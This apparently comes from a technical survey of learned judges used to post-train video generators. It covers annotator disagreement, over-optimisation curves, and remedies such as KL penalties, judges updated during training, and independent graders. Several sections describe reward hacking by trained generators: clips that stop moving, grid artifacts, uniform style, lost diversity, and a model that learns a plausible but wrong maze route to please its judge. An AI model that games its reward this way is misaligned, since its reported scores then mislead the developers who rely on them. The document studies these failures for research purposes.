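VideoReward and AesRM-Base each agree with the other team's annotators at a rate close to chance. AesRM-CoT, which writes out its reasoning, scores about ten points lower with the other team's annotators than with its own, compared with a seventeen-point drop for AesRM-Base. Working through explicit criteria may make it depend less on the six experts' habits, but this is a single comparison.

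The most surprising result is in the last row, for the LAION Aesthetic Predictor, a small network that estimates how highly people would rate a photograph and was not trained on video. It agreed with VideoReward's annotators on visual quality more often than either version of AesRM did, and with the art experts more often than VideoReward did. AesRM and VideoReward both learned from trained annotators' comparisons of videos, but that gave them no advantage over the predictor when they were tested against annotators they hadn't learned from.

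The gap can't all be attributed to disagreement about beauty. AesVideo-Bench's overall label also reflects physics and camera instructions, but Han and colleagues compared it with only VideoReward's visual-quality score. They left out its motion and text-alignment scores, which partly cover physics and camera instructions. The mismatch was reversed when AesRM was tested on VideoGen-RewardBench, because AesRM judges 15 criteria and the labels covered one dimension.

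Descriptions of the test pairs in VideoGen-RewardBench also conflict. Han and colleagues describe about 1,300 pairs from the same distribution as VideoReward's training set, whereas KwaiVGI describes 26,500 pairs from a separate source. VideoReward's visual-quality accuracy is almost the same in both accounts, so the smaller figure may be a mistake. If it is correct, VideoReward had the same kind of home advantage on this benchmark that AesRM has on AesVideo-Bench.

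Generator identity might explain some of AesRM's lead too, because its training and test clips come from the same four generators. If one generator supplied most of the experts' favourites, AesRM could have learned to recognise that generator's look, which would help little on clips from other generators. The five-fold predictor would show how well generator names alone predict the experts' preferences, and it needs only the existing labels and each clip's generator name.

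A judge's accuracy can fall as much when the generators change as when the experts change. Liu and colleagues report that VideoScore was right on 71.7% of pairs from GenAI-Bench, whose two-second clips come mostly from early generators, but on only 50.2% of pairs from VideoGen-RewardBench. VideoReward scored 72.9% and 73.6% on the same tests, so a judge can perform similarly on both kinds of footage. Separating the effect of the annotators' preferences from that of the footage would require the two teams' annotators to label the same clips under both sets of guidelines.

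## What happens when a generator is trained against a learned judge?

A judge's accuracy can fall sharply on clips unlike its training clips, as VideoScore's did on newer generators. Post-training a generator against the judge makes this more likely, because each update that raises the judge's score also changes the clips it has to score next. The judge's errors matter even when the generator stays the same and someone picks the highest-scoring clip.

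### A worked case

Suppose that a judge's score for a clip is the clip's true quality plus an error:

score = quality + error

If a judge's score is the sum of a clip's quality and an independent error, each normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring of 16 clips has an expected score of about 2.5. Its expected quality is half that, about 1.25, because quality and error contribute equally to the spread in scores. A perfect judge would pick a clip with an expected quality of 1.77.

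With other amounts of error, the expected quality of a clip with a given score is

expected quality = score × Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the error's standard deviation is 2, only a fifth of the score reflects quality. The highest-scoring of 16 samples then has a score of about 3.9 and a quality of about 0.8.

The score exaggerates the improvement, but quality still rises. In the original example, the top-scoring clip out of 1,000 has a score of about 4.6 and a quality of about 2.3. With errors of this kind, selecting from more clips never lowers expected quality.

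Quality can fall if the judge's errors are occasionally huge. Suppose that one clip in 1,000 has a flicker that adds 20 points to its score and is unrelated to its quality. The top-scoring clip out of 100 has an average quality of about 1.6. With 1,000 clips, there is a 63% chance that at least one flickers and takes the top score, so the average quality of the top-scoring clip drops to about 1.0.

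The judge's errors can also grow as the generator's output moves away from the judge's training data. If training makes the flicker common, the judge must score many clips unlike any that annotators labelled. This is the usual explanation for failures in video, although rare large errors may be what first leads the generator to the flaw.

### The curves measured for language models

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a study of language models. Asking people to rate thousands of outputs at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with six billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller judges on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a small judge and tracked the large reward model's score,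 which they treated as the true reward.

At first the two rewards rose together. Then the small judge's score kept rising while the true reward levelled off and fell. The researchers describe the true reward R as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model's outputs and the original's:

Best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly over-optimisation erodes it. Both depend on the judge and the method. For best-of-N, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or choosing the best of about 150 samples. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1).

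In the worked case, a generator that reaches the optimum for a given KL penalty raises its average score by 2d and its average quality by d, however large d becomes. This corresponds to α = 1 and β = 0 in the formulas, so the β term represents harm that independent, normally distributed errors can't cause.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it still held when they tested it with 60,000. Larger judges and more training pairs gave better true rewards, but judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, and its true reward peaked at almost the same distance.

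Methods that train without a separate judge, such as DPO, don't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts as the true reward. The position of the peak should also depend on how many comparisons the judge learned from, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines this relationship theoretically.

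Nobody appears to have published equivalent curves for video, with distance from the original generator on one axis and human ratings on the other. The best-of-N version should be feasible, because its KL divergence depends only on the number of samples:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

Raters could compare clips chosen from 4, 16, 64 and 256 candidates, which would not require calculating the generator's probabilities. The available evidence for video is mainly automatic scores from a few points during training.

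### Training against a frozen latent judge

In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) built a judge that uses the internal states of Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, a generator with 1.3 billion parameters, to score noisy, compressed videos without decoding them. They trained the judge on preference pairs with a Bradley-Terry loss, froze it, and then trained the generator by passing the judge's gradient back through a single sampling step.

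When the generator was trained without any anchor to existing videos, the judge's score approached 0.95, close to its maximum of 1, within about 20 updates. The videos began to blur around step 15, had grid-like patterns by step 24 and had collapsed by step 100.

In a second run, the researchers added the ordinary flow-matching loss on videos from their dataset, which pulls the generator back towards those videos. The damage was slower:

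| Step | Judge's score during training | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 |

The last three columns are automatic scores from VBench. Dynamic degree appears to be the percentage of clips that VBench classifies as moving, not the amount of movement in them, since the three values match 49, 39 and 20 clips out of 72. Subject consistency improved as fewer clips moved, because a subject that stays still is easy to keep consistent.

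Su and colleagues attribute the failure to the generator producing videos unlike those the judge was trained on. In the judge's feature space, generated and real videos formed almost separate groups, and the generated ones clustered in a high-scoring region. In a separate check at a fixed noise level, the judge gave generated videos an average score of 0.781 at step 1,000, compared with 0.540 for real ones.

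However, the judge already favoured generated videos before training, by 0.666 to 0.551. That is almost half of the final gap, so the generator's drift can't explain all of it. The label "real" may also be imprecise, because the researchers' training pairs come from VideoDPO, the same set of generated videos that UnifiedReward learned from.

The anchor may have removed some of the motion. In *SHIFT* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026), ordinary fine-tuning on real videos without a judge cut the dynamic degree of an image-to-video generator from 0.67 to 0.33. Su and colleagues don't report a run with the anchor but no judge, which would have separated the anchor's effect from the judge's.

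Some of their results also conflict. In another table, a frozen-judge run at step 500 had barely changed in dynamic degree, at 67.06, but its imaging quality had fallen to 60.01. The judge's score, plotted for an anchored run, has no clear upward trend over 2,500 updates. These may be different runs. If so, a frozen judge can damage either motion or picture quality, and the anchor can also prevent the generator from learning much from the judge.

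A comparison of four versions of the judge links these failures to the judge's quality. Each version uses features from a different depth of the generator. The second column gives the number of updates before the share of moving clips fell below 30%.

| Generator block | Updates | Correlation with imaging quality | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 850 | 0.54 | 76.4% |
| 12 | 510 | 0.43 | 74.1% |
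| 4 | 420 | 0.41 | 68.2% |
| 16 | 290 | 0.37 | 71.6% |

The most accurate judge lasted longest, but the least accurate one outlasted the judge from block 16. Ranking the four judges by their scores' correlation with imaging quality matched the order of how long they lasted. With only four judges, an exact match would happen by chance one time in 24, so this is weak evidence at most. Still, it suggests testing how a judge's scores relate to quality on the generator's own clips, as well as its accuracy on labelled pairs.

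### Training curves for PickScore and VideoReward

The judges in *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) score decoded video, but they failed too. Each experiment started from the same 1.3-billion-parameter generator, trained it with gradients from a different judge, and tracked its overall score on VBench 2.0.

With PickScore, the image judge, the overall score fell early and ended far below the untrained generator's 52.99. The best checkpoint from this run scored only 49.62. With VideoReward, the score rose to 53.55 at step 500 and then gradually declined. The score rose and fell similarly when the judge was a general vision-language model answering a single yes-or-no question, with a best score of 53.70. With the method that *Diffusion-DRF* proposes, the score stayed above its starting value for much longer, but it also collapsed after about 3,000 steps.

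VideoReward's early gain was only 0.56 points and came from a single run. Three repeats of the proposed method had a standard deviation of 0.26 points, so a gain of that size could be partly luck. The best checkpoint was also chosen using the same benchmark that measured the gain, which inflates every method's score.

In PickScore's run, the score for human fidelity rose slightly, from 80.65 to 81.89, and materials rose from 36.23 to 66.67, but creativity fell from 53.79 to 35.97. A team that tracked only the first two scores would have concluded that training was working.

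No human raters judged the PickScore or VideoReward runs, so the evidence for the rise and fall under VideoReward comes entirely from automatic scores. The one human study in *Diffusion-DRF* compared a generator trained with the paper's own method to the untrained generator on how well videos matched their prompts. Sixteen annotators each judged 600 pairs. They preferred the trained generator in 29% of comparisons and the untrained one in 17%, and called 54% ties.

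### Lost motion

The most common failure in these experiments is that videos stop moving. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, trained Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B on VideoReward's three scores, one of which is motion quality. Dynamic degree fell from 54.17 to 2.78, which would be 2 moving clips out of 72. The overall VBench score also fell, from 76.02 to 71.04.

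The next experiment replaced VideoReward's visual-quality score with HPSv3, a newer judge trained on people's choices between images. The overall score rose to 80.39, well above its starting point, but dynamic degree was still only 5.56. Someone relying on the overall score would therefore have chosen a generator that produces almost entirely static scenes.

An image judge allows this because it does not reward movement, and a moving subject is more likely to be blurred or distorted in any one frame. *Reward-Forcing* (2026) describes a smaller version of the problem. Applying ImageReward to randomly chosen frames lowered the measured degree of motion by more than ten points, which the paper attributes to the judge having no information that connects frames.

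VideoReward is harder to explain because its instructions penalise stillness. But its motion score also covers stability and physical plausibility, and a still clip can't wobble or show a ball passing through a dog's muzzle. If the judge penalises bad movement more reliably than a lack of movement, the generator can raise its score most easily by producing still clips. The judge's training pairs may not have corrected this, since generators in 2024 rarely produced nearly frozen clips of very high quality to compare with ordinary moving ones.

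*Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026) supports the idea that a motion score can favour stillness. Fine-tuning a video editor against a combined reward cut motion by 61% on clips with genuine movement, while an automatic score for matching the text improved. People also compared clips with versions whose motion the researchers had damaged, for example by holding frames. A judge's motion-quality score agreed with the human majority on only 23% of these pairs, excluding the judge's ties. A judge that ignored motion would be right about half the time, so this one usually scored the wrong clip higher.

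That test was small, with 100 trials made from 30 source clips, and it used edited video. In IsoVRBench, VideoReward usually preferred the original to a version with held frames, so the preference for damaged motion isn't universal. The result is still useful because it compares the judge directly with people, whereas dynamic degree is another automatic score.

### Other failures

Training against a judge that receives only motion information can worsen the generator's picture quality. Ye and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish real from generated videos using optical flow, an estimate of where each pixel moves between frames. The network works as a reward in the same way as a preference model, though it isn't one. When they trained an image-to-video generator on this reward alone, its VBench motion score rose from 85.89 to 91.01, but its appearance score fell from 83.68 to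 81.62 and its FVD worsened from 395.87 to 502.60. The reward contained little information about appearance, so appearance could get worse without lowering the reward much.

An earlier version of the same idea failed in another way. A simple flow equation equals zero if a pixel keeps its brightness as it moves, so the researchers tried training the generator to keep the equation's value close to zero. The generator produced blurry, static videos, which satisfy the equation closely.

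Training can also produce videos that are convincing but wrong. In *Wan-R1* (2026), a general vision-language model judged whether generated videos showed the correct route through a maze. The generator learned to move the figure along a plausible but incorrect path, apparently because the judge responded to how much a video looked like a solution and did not check the route. Judges that are insensitive to frame order can allow a similar error, because training on their scores does little to teach a generator to put events in the right sequence.

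Style shift is another failure. After training with PickScore or VideoReward, the generator in *Diffusion-DRF* tended to give videos a stylised look that wasn't in the prompts. A judge trained on people's choices learns which looks they usually prefer, and if it gives too little weight to the prompt, training can push the generator toward the same look for every video. *Diffusion-DRF* shows example videos of this but doesn't count how often it happened.

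Training also reduced the variety of the videos. The VBench 2.0 diversity score fell from 58.6 to 52.4 with VideoReward and to 29.5 with PickScore. Neither judge could have detected this, because each scores one video at a time. If a prompt asks for a dog on a beach, a judge can give a high score to the same brown dog from the same camera angle every time. A pairwise judge that compares two clips for quality would not penalise them for being alike either. Flow-GRPO's image experiments also lost diversity without the KL penalty.

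Repeated textures are better documented for images than for video. *Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lists repetitive structures and exaggerated local patterns among the typical signs of reward hacking in image generators. The closest example in video is the grid-like artifacts in Su and colleagues' unanchored run. Their judge scored noisy, compressed states and never received the decoded picture, where the grid was visible. It also probably hadn't learned to penalize such patterns, because its training pairs were unlikely to include them.

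### How hard each method pushes

Best-of-N selection can only choose from clips that the unmodified generator makes, and it can make any kind of clip at most N times as common. If a certain glitch appears in one clip in a million, best-of-16 selection will return a clip with that glitch at most 16 times in a million, however high the judge scores it. The KL divergence from the unmodified generator is about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000, so even a large increase in sampling changes the output only moderately.

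Reinforcement learning has no such limit unless the developer adds one. Each update makes high-scoring clips more likely, and the updated generator then produces the next group of clips. A glitch has to appear by chance before the judge can reward it, but each rewarded round can then make it more common. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

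They also found that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-N for the same improvement. When they compared the methods at equal judge scores, the results were much closer, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in true reward. The rise in the judge's score is therefore a better measure of how much a method has optimized against the judge, at least with a single judge.

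Direct gradients show how a small change to each pixel, or each value in the compressed video, would change the judge's score, which gives the generator more information than the score alone. Training can therefore move straight towards a flaw that has never appeared in a sample. Changes too small for a person to notice can add up to a large increase in score. The method requires a judge whose score can be differentiated with respect to the video, so a written verdict alone is not enough.

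The length of the gradient's path probably also matters. Su and colleagues' judge scored the compressed video, so gradients passed through only one sampling step, and their unanchored generator collapsed within 100 updates. In *Diffusion-DRF*, gradients passed through the video decoder and the last four sampling steps, and the VideoReward run was still at its best around step 500. The judges and learning methods also differed, so path length alone can't explain the difference.

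Direct gradients can also be faster to compute. In *Diffusion-DRF*, an update with VideoReward's gradients took 22.5 seconds on 16 GPUs, compared with 75 seconds for Flow-GRPO, which has to generate a group of videos for each prompt.

But methods that use only the judge's scores, and not its gradient, can change a generator just as much. In the run that left almost every clip motionless, Choi and colleagues generated clips, scored them with VideoReward, and moved the generator's velocity predictions towards high-scoring clips and away from low-scoring ones. Nothing in the training kept the generator close to its original version.

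Flow-GRPO, by contrast, barely changed the same generator in their comparison. Dynamic degree went from 54.17 to 55.56, VideoReward's motion score fell from 0.35 to 0.27, and the overall VBench score stayed at about 76. It avoided the loss of motion but didn't raise the scores it was meant to improve. None of these video experiments keeps the judge, generator and amount of training fixed while changing the optimisation method, so they can't establish which method is safest for a given gain in quality.

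## What reduces over-optimisation, and how well do the remedies work?

### Keeping the generator near a reference

The simplest remedy is a KL penalty, which limits how far training can move the generator from a reference.

A KL penalty gives weaker protection if the reference model is also updated during training. Li and colleagues used a KL penalty when post-training video generators, but updated the reference every 10 steps. At the optimum, a penalty with coefficient β multiplies a clip's relative probability by exp(reward/β). If the current generator then becomes the new reference, the next 10-step period multiplies the probability by that factor again. Their 300 training steps contain 30 such periods, so if each reached its optimum, the total effect would match that of a fixed reference with a β one-thirtieth as large. Ten steps probably fall well short of the optimum, but a moving reference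 still only slows the generator's drift and doesn't limit how far it can go.

In SHIFT, Ye and colleagues anchor the generator to real videos instead. Each update minimises a sum of two terms:

loss = A × (error on a generated clip) + (error on a real clip)

The error is the squared difference between the noise added to a clip and the generator's prediction of that noise. A is the judge's score for the generated clip minus an average score. The generator learns to imitate its own clip when A is positive and to move away from it when A is negative. The second term is ordinary training on real videos, which serve as a fixed anchor.

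Ye and colleagues argue that real videos suit this purpose because their motion is correct by definition, but fine-tuning on real videos alone halved the dynamic degree in their test. When Su and colleagues trained against a frozen judge, a data anchor prevented a quick collapse, but most clips still stopped moving. Such an anchor seems to protect picture quality better than motion.

### Updating the judge as the generator changes

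A frozen judge never learns from the strange clips that training produces. SHIFT therefore retrains its judge, a network that scores how real a video's motion looks, alongside the generator:

1. The generator makes a batch of clips, and the method draws an equal number of real ones.
2. The judge scores both batches, which gives the value of A for each generated clip.
3. The judge takes a training step to distinguish the real clips from the generated ones.
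4. The generator takes a training step on the two-part loss.

Steps 3 and 4 repeat several times before the generator makes a new batch. If the generator produces movement that the judge scores as real, the judge's next updates train it on those clips labelled as generated, which should lower their scores. A second SHIFT judge follows points through each video, chosen at random each time so that the generator can't tailor its motion to a fixed set.

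This judge learns what looks real, which is a different thing from what people prefer. Su and colleagues warn that such a judge can succeed by detecting harmless traces of the generator, and training then removes those traces without making the video better. Their own method, CORE, adds preference pairs to address this:

1. For each prompt, CORE takes a preferred and a less preferred video from the dataset, and the generator makes a third.
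2. It brings all three to the same noise level.
3. The judge's small scoring layers take ten training steps, each with newly generated clips. They learn to score the preferred video above the generated one and, with half the weight, above the less preferred one.
4. CORE freezes those layers and updates the generator once.

The generator's reward loss compares its clip with the preferred video for the same prompt:

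reward loss = max(0, score of preferred video − score of generated clip)

Once the generated clip scores as high as the preferred video, the loss is zero, so a higher score brings no further gain. The loss was zero on 44% of the generator's updates. The ordinary training loss also keeps the generator near the data, as does a term that pulls the generated clip's features inside the judge towards those of the preferred video.

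Updating the judge alone didn't prevent over-optimisation. In one run, Su and colleagues updated the judge but gave the generator a fixed target score and left out the feature term. Dynamic degree rose from 68.1 to 89.7 by step 300, then fell to 77.8 at step 400 and 19.4 at step 750. The judge's scores stayed near 0.55 for all clips, so the generator never reached its target of 0.9 and the loss kept pushing it towards higher scores.

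The next table compares the VBench scores of three versions that started from the same partly trained generator. All three update the judge.

| Version | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator before post-training | 68.1 | 67.9 | 96.4 |
| Fixed target score | 56.9 | 64.1 | 96.7 |
| Preferred video's score as target | 69.4 | 65.9 | 95.9 |
| The same, plus the feature term (two strengths) | 81.9 and 84.7 | 61.2 and 61.5 | 91.4 and 91.2 |

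The relative target kept the amount of motion steady, while the feature term increased it but lowered picture quality. Su and colleagues explain that the feature term makes the generator copy the camera and object movement of the matching preferred video. The added motion may therefore come more from imitating the dataset than from a better judge.

CORE's headline results look better than those in this table. Su and colleagues report a dynamic degree of 86.7, imaging quality of 64.4 and an average of 84.05 over six VBench scores, compared with an average of 81.4 for the untrained generator. But none of the runs in their full list match those figures. The two runs with the feature term average 81.0 and 81.4, no improvement over the untrained generator. They also report that VBench's total score rose from 83.96 to 84.92. All of this evidence comes from automatic scoring of one generator with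 1.3 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether people would prefer CORE's videos.

### Asking a frozen model many questions

The method in *Diffusion-DRF* goes the other way and leaves its judge, a general vision-language model, unchanged. It tries to make the judge harder to exploit by asking for much more than one score. Preparation takes place before training:

1. A language model splits a real video's caption into elements such as objects, people, background and interactions.
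2. It turns them into yes-or-no questions about text alignment, physical plausibility and visual quality.
3. The vision-language model writes a reference answer to each question, a "yes" or "no" followed by an explanation. For physics and visual quality, it bases the answer on the real video.
4. The method keeps only examples whose reference answers are all "yes", which leaves 5,077 captioned videos and 24,252 questions.

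During training, the generator makes a clip from the caption. The frozen model then computes how probable each word of the reference answer is, given that clip. If the reference answer describes a dog catching a ball, a clip with no catch should make those words less probable. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the answer's words, and its gradient passes back through the model and the video decoder into the generator.

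Each word is predicted from the correct words before it, so one bad prediction doesn't affect the later ones. The detailed wording also gives the generator more information about what is missing than a single score could. But the loss averages over all words equally, and an answer can be up to 512 tokens long, so the "yes" itself makes up a tiny part of the loss. The generator can then lower the loss by making the model's usual phrases more probable.

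This method raised the overall VBench 2.0 score from 52.99 to 55.38, while a single yes-or-no question or VideoReward added less than a point. The extra questions helped, but they only delayed the collapse. A frozen model also keeps its weaknesses. General models, for example, do poorly on reordered clips, so training a generator on their answers would do little to teach it the order of events.

These gains can't be compared with CORE's. Both methods start from the same generator, but Su and colleagues report a VBench 2.0 score of 56.3 for it before training, higher than the 55.38 that *Diffusion-DRF* reports after training. The two papers use different video settings, and their starting scores differ by more than either method's improvement.

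*RewardVerse* also breaks a judgment into parts, but its judge is trained. The judge writes a list of weighted criteria from the prompt before it receives the video, so it can't loosen them to suit a weak clip. The criteria address general models' tendency to give nearly every video a similar, fairly high score. In a test on 240 videos, adding criteria raised the standard deviation of one model's expected scores from 0.26 to 0.47. Because GRPO rescales the scores anyway, the criteria help in post-training only if they also rank the clips better.

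### Rewarding wins within a group

Pref-GRPO replaces a clip's score with the share of comparisons it wins against other clips for the same prompt, which limits the effect of a single extreme score. Suppose seven clips in a group of eight score the same and a flicker gives the eighth an extra 20 points. Under ordinary GRPO, the flickering clip's advantage is √7, or about 2.65. With win rates, the top clip in a consistently ranked group of eight has an advantage of 1.53.

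However, the flickering clip still wins every comparison, so training makes flicker more common, though less strongly than before. Win rates also depend only on the current group. If every clip in the group is nearly motionless, one of them still wins, and the reward doesn't reflect the loss of motion across the group.

Han and colleagues used Pref-GRPO to train the video generator Wan2.2-TI2V-5B with several judges. All the tuned generators scored better than the original, but the choice of judge mattered little. When AesRM-CoT compared each tuned generator's clips with the original's, the generator trained with it had a net win of 33.5 points, and one trained with the LAION Aesthetic Predictor, the small network built to rate photographs, had 33.3. These results cover only finished generators, not how human preference changed during training, so they don't show whether training on win rates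 delays over-optimisation in video.

### Training the judge on controlled changes

Another approach is to repair the judge before post-training. Li and colleagues applied the eight controlled changes from IsoVRBench to new prompts, producing 20,000 pairs for each change, and trained two judges on all 160,000 pairs. Both judges have the same design and base model as VideoReward. IsoVRM-Q2 started from the base model and used no human preference labels. IsoVRM-VR started from the finished VideoReward, so it combines human labels with controlled changes.

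The table gives each judge's accuracy. Ties count as errors in the first row and are left out of the others.

| Test | VideoReward | IsoVRM-Q2 | IsoVRM-VR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered segments | 60.8% | 84.9% | 89.5% |
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 73.2% | 71.5% | 73.3% |
| GenAI-Bench | 69.9% | 67.9% | 68.2% |
| VBench 2.0 pairs | 56.3% | 60.1% | 63.5% |
| MJ-Bench-Video | 66.4% | 61.2% | 69.0% |

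The first row shows that a judge of this size can learn to detect reordering. The test uses new prompts but the same eight changes as the training, so it provides little evidence about flaws that the training left out. On human labels, IsoVRM-Q2 comes within about two points of VideoReward on the two large older benchmarks, which is impressive for a judge trained without human preferences. The last row covers only 116 pairs and has a standard error of more than four points.

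The gain on VBench 2.0 may partly reflect an old shortcut, judging a video by how strong its generator is. IsoVRM-VR ranks that benchmark's four generators in the same order as people do, but it exaggerates the gaps. People prefer Kling in 64.6% of its comparisons and CogVideo in 28.1%, whereas IsoVRM-VR's scores imply 81.2% and 9.7%. Three of the controlled changes swap the generator, which directly teaches a judge to separate strong generators from weak ones. Leaving out those three lowered IsoVRM-Q2's results by less than two points on each of the other benchmarks, so the other five changes also teach something useful.

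### The generators trained with those judges

Li and colleagues then used GRPO to train Wan2.2-TI2V-5B three times, once each with VideoReward, IsoVRM-Q2 and IsoVRM-VR as the judge. Each run generated eight videos per prompt and gave text alignment twice the weight of either visual quality or motion quality. After 300 steps, raters compared the three generators on 80 prompts not used in training, without knowing which generator had made each clip. They compared every pair of generators in three separate passes, so each generator appeared in 480 comparisons.

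| Judge used in training | Wins out of 480 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| IsoVRM-Q2 (no human preference labels) | 266 | 55.4% |
| IsoVRM-VR (both kinds of data) | 246 | 51.2% |
| VideoReward (human preference labels) | 208 | 43.3% |

IsoVRM-Q2's generator won 56.2% of direct comparisons with VideoReward's, and IsoVRM-VR's won 57.1%. Both results are encouraging, but each comes from 80 prompts judged three times. The standard error is about four points after allowing for the overlap between passes, so neither lead quite reaches two standard errors. The evidence that VideoReward's generator is the weakest of the three is somewhat stronger, because it lost to both of the others.

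Any two passes agreed on 59.4% of comparisons on average, when random choices would agree on 50%. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.18. The raters weren't simply guessing, because the three verdicts for a prompt within a pass formed a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) only 2.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. Each pass almost always ranked the three clips consistently, but the ranking often differed between passes, so taste may explain much of the disagreement.

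The study also leaves out the original generator, so it shows which of three trained generators people liked most, but not whether they preferred its clips to those from before training.

VBench 2.0 does include the original. The next table gives its average over 18 dimensions and some of the individual scores. The last row is calculated from those scores.

| VBench 2.0 score | Before training | VideoReward | IsoVRM-Q2 | IsoVRM-VR |
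|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 18 dimensions | 47.3 | 49.0 | 49.8 | 51.5 |
| Camera motion | 15.7 | 7.4 | 16.7 | 10.2 |
| Order of motions | 19.9 | 17.1 | 17.7 | 13.8 |
| Motion rationality | 44.8 | 43.1 | 37.9 | 41.4 |
| Mechanics | 64.4 | 54.8 | 52.3 | 55.3 |
| Multi-view consistency | 30.7 | 33.4 | 70.3 | 70.0 |
| Diversity | 47.6 | 64.3 | 60.9 | 81.0 |
| Average without the last two dimensions | 48.3 | 49.0 | 47.9 | 48.5 |

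Training with VideoReward raised the average score from 47.3 to 49.0, but this hid a drop of more than half in the camera-motion score, from 15.7 to 7.4. On 108 videos, successes fell from 17 to 8.

The lead of the IsoVRM generators depends heavily on one dimension, multi-view consistency. Li and colleagues write that removing it reverses IsoVRM-VR's lead over VideoReward, but in their listed scores the lead only shrinks, from 2.6 points to 0.6. It reverses only when diversity is also removed. IsoVRM-Q2's smaller lead reverses when multi-view consistency alone is removed. Without both dimensions, IsoVRM-Q2's generator scores slightly below the original generator.

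IsoVRM-VR was the best of the three judges at detecting clips with reordered motions, yet its generator was the worst at producing movements in the requested order. A judge's ability to detect scrambled clips evidently doesn't guarantee that its generator will learn to order movements correctly. The original generator probably never made scrambled clips, so this ability rarely affected which of its eight clips scored highest.

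### Why the training judge can't be the only grader

Training favours clips that the judge scores highly, including those it overrates. In the earlier example, where the judge's errors vary as much as quality does, the best-scoring of 16 clips had an expected score of 2.5 but an expected quality of only 1.25. A second judge with equally large but unrelated errors would give the same clip an expected score of 1.25, equal to its expected quality. If the two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second judge's expected score would be about 1.9, so a second judge helps less when its errors are similar to the first's.

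AesRM's post-training results show how much the choice of judge can matter. Han and colleagues fine-tuned Wan2.2-TI2V-5B on high-quality reference videos, using different judges to weight the examples. They trained one version on the reference videos without a judge. In the table, a net win is the percentage of clips that beat the original generator's minus the percentage that lose. The last two columns give average scores for single clips.

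| Training | AesRM-CoT, net win | AesRM-Base, net win | VideoReward, visual quality | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | – | – | −0.592 | 2.817 |
| Reference videos, no judge | 18.7 | 3.7 | −0.493 | 2.892 |
| Weighted by VideoReward | 15.3 | −0.6 | −0.512 | 2.882 |
| Weighted by AesRM-Base | 31.7 | 6.0 | −0.485 | 2.910 |
| Weighted by AesRM-CoT | 33.9 | 1.4 | −0.471 | 2.911 |

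AesRM-CoT gives the generator it helped train a net win of 33.9 points over the original. AesRM-Base, which learned from the same six experts, gives that generator a net win of only 1.4 points, less than it gives a generator trained without a judge. AesRM-CoT scores every version higher than AesRM-Base does, so bias towards the generator it helped train doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, a team using only AesRM-CoT would reach a very different conclusion from a team using only AesRM-Base.

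VideoReward and UnifiedReward, which the AesRM runs did not use, both ranked the two AesRM generators first. That is better evidence of a real improvement. Training on the reference videos without a judge achieved about four fifths of AesRM-CoT's gain on both scores, so most of the gain came from those videos. But ArtiMuse, another outside judge, which rates the aesthetics of images, ranked the two AesRM generators below the other tuned versions.

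Han and colleagues also asked aesthetic experts to compare clips from before and after training with AesRM-CoT, using 1,200 videos sampled from AesVideo-Bench. About 45% of generations improved noticeably, and three quarters of the improvements came from aesthetic factors such as lighting and composition. Their discussion of the study doesn't separate the remaining 55% into unchanged and worse. The net gain would be 35 points if 10% got worse, but if 50% did, more clips would have worsened than improved. Training also drew on AesVideo-Bench, so some test prompts may have appeared in training, and the comparison with the original generator doesn't separate AesRM's contribution from that of the reference videos.

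### Checks on a tuned generator

A developer can start by grading the tuned generator with a judge that had no role in training, preferably one with a different base model and different annotators. AesRM-Base and AesRM-CoT share both, which makes them less suitable for checking each other. Two judges that are equally insensitive to frame order, for example, will miss the same mistakes. Disagreements between judges show which clips people should review.

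Motion and variety need their own measurements. Consistency scores can't replace a measure of motion. In Su and colleagues' run with a fixed target, subject consistency was highest when dynamic degree reached 19.4. The amount of motion also has to suit the prompt. To measure variety, a developer can generate many clips for one prompt and check how much they differ. Variety doesn't always fall (all three of Li and colleagues' runs raised the diversity score), so it is worth measuring before adding a stronger penalty to protect it.

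Human comparisons are most useful when they cover several checkpoints, include the original generator and allow ties. A single early study can't show what happens later in training, and the run whose dynamic degree fell from 89.7 to 19.4 would have looked like a success at step 300. If the only study is at the end, it can't show whether an earlier checkpoint was better. The studies also need enough prompts. With one verdict on each of 80 prompts, a generator needs to win about 61% of comparisons to be two standard errors above an even split. Detecting a true win rate of 55% by the same margin takes about 400 prompts. Repeated verdicts on the same prompts help less than new prompts.

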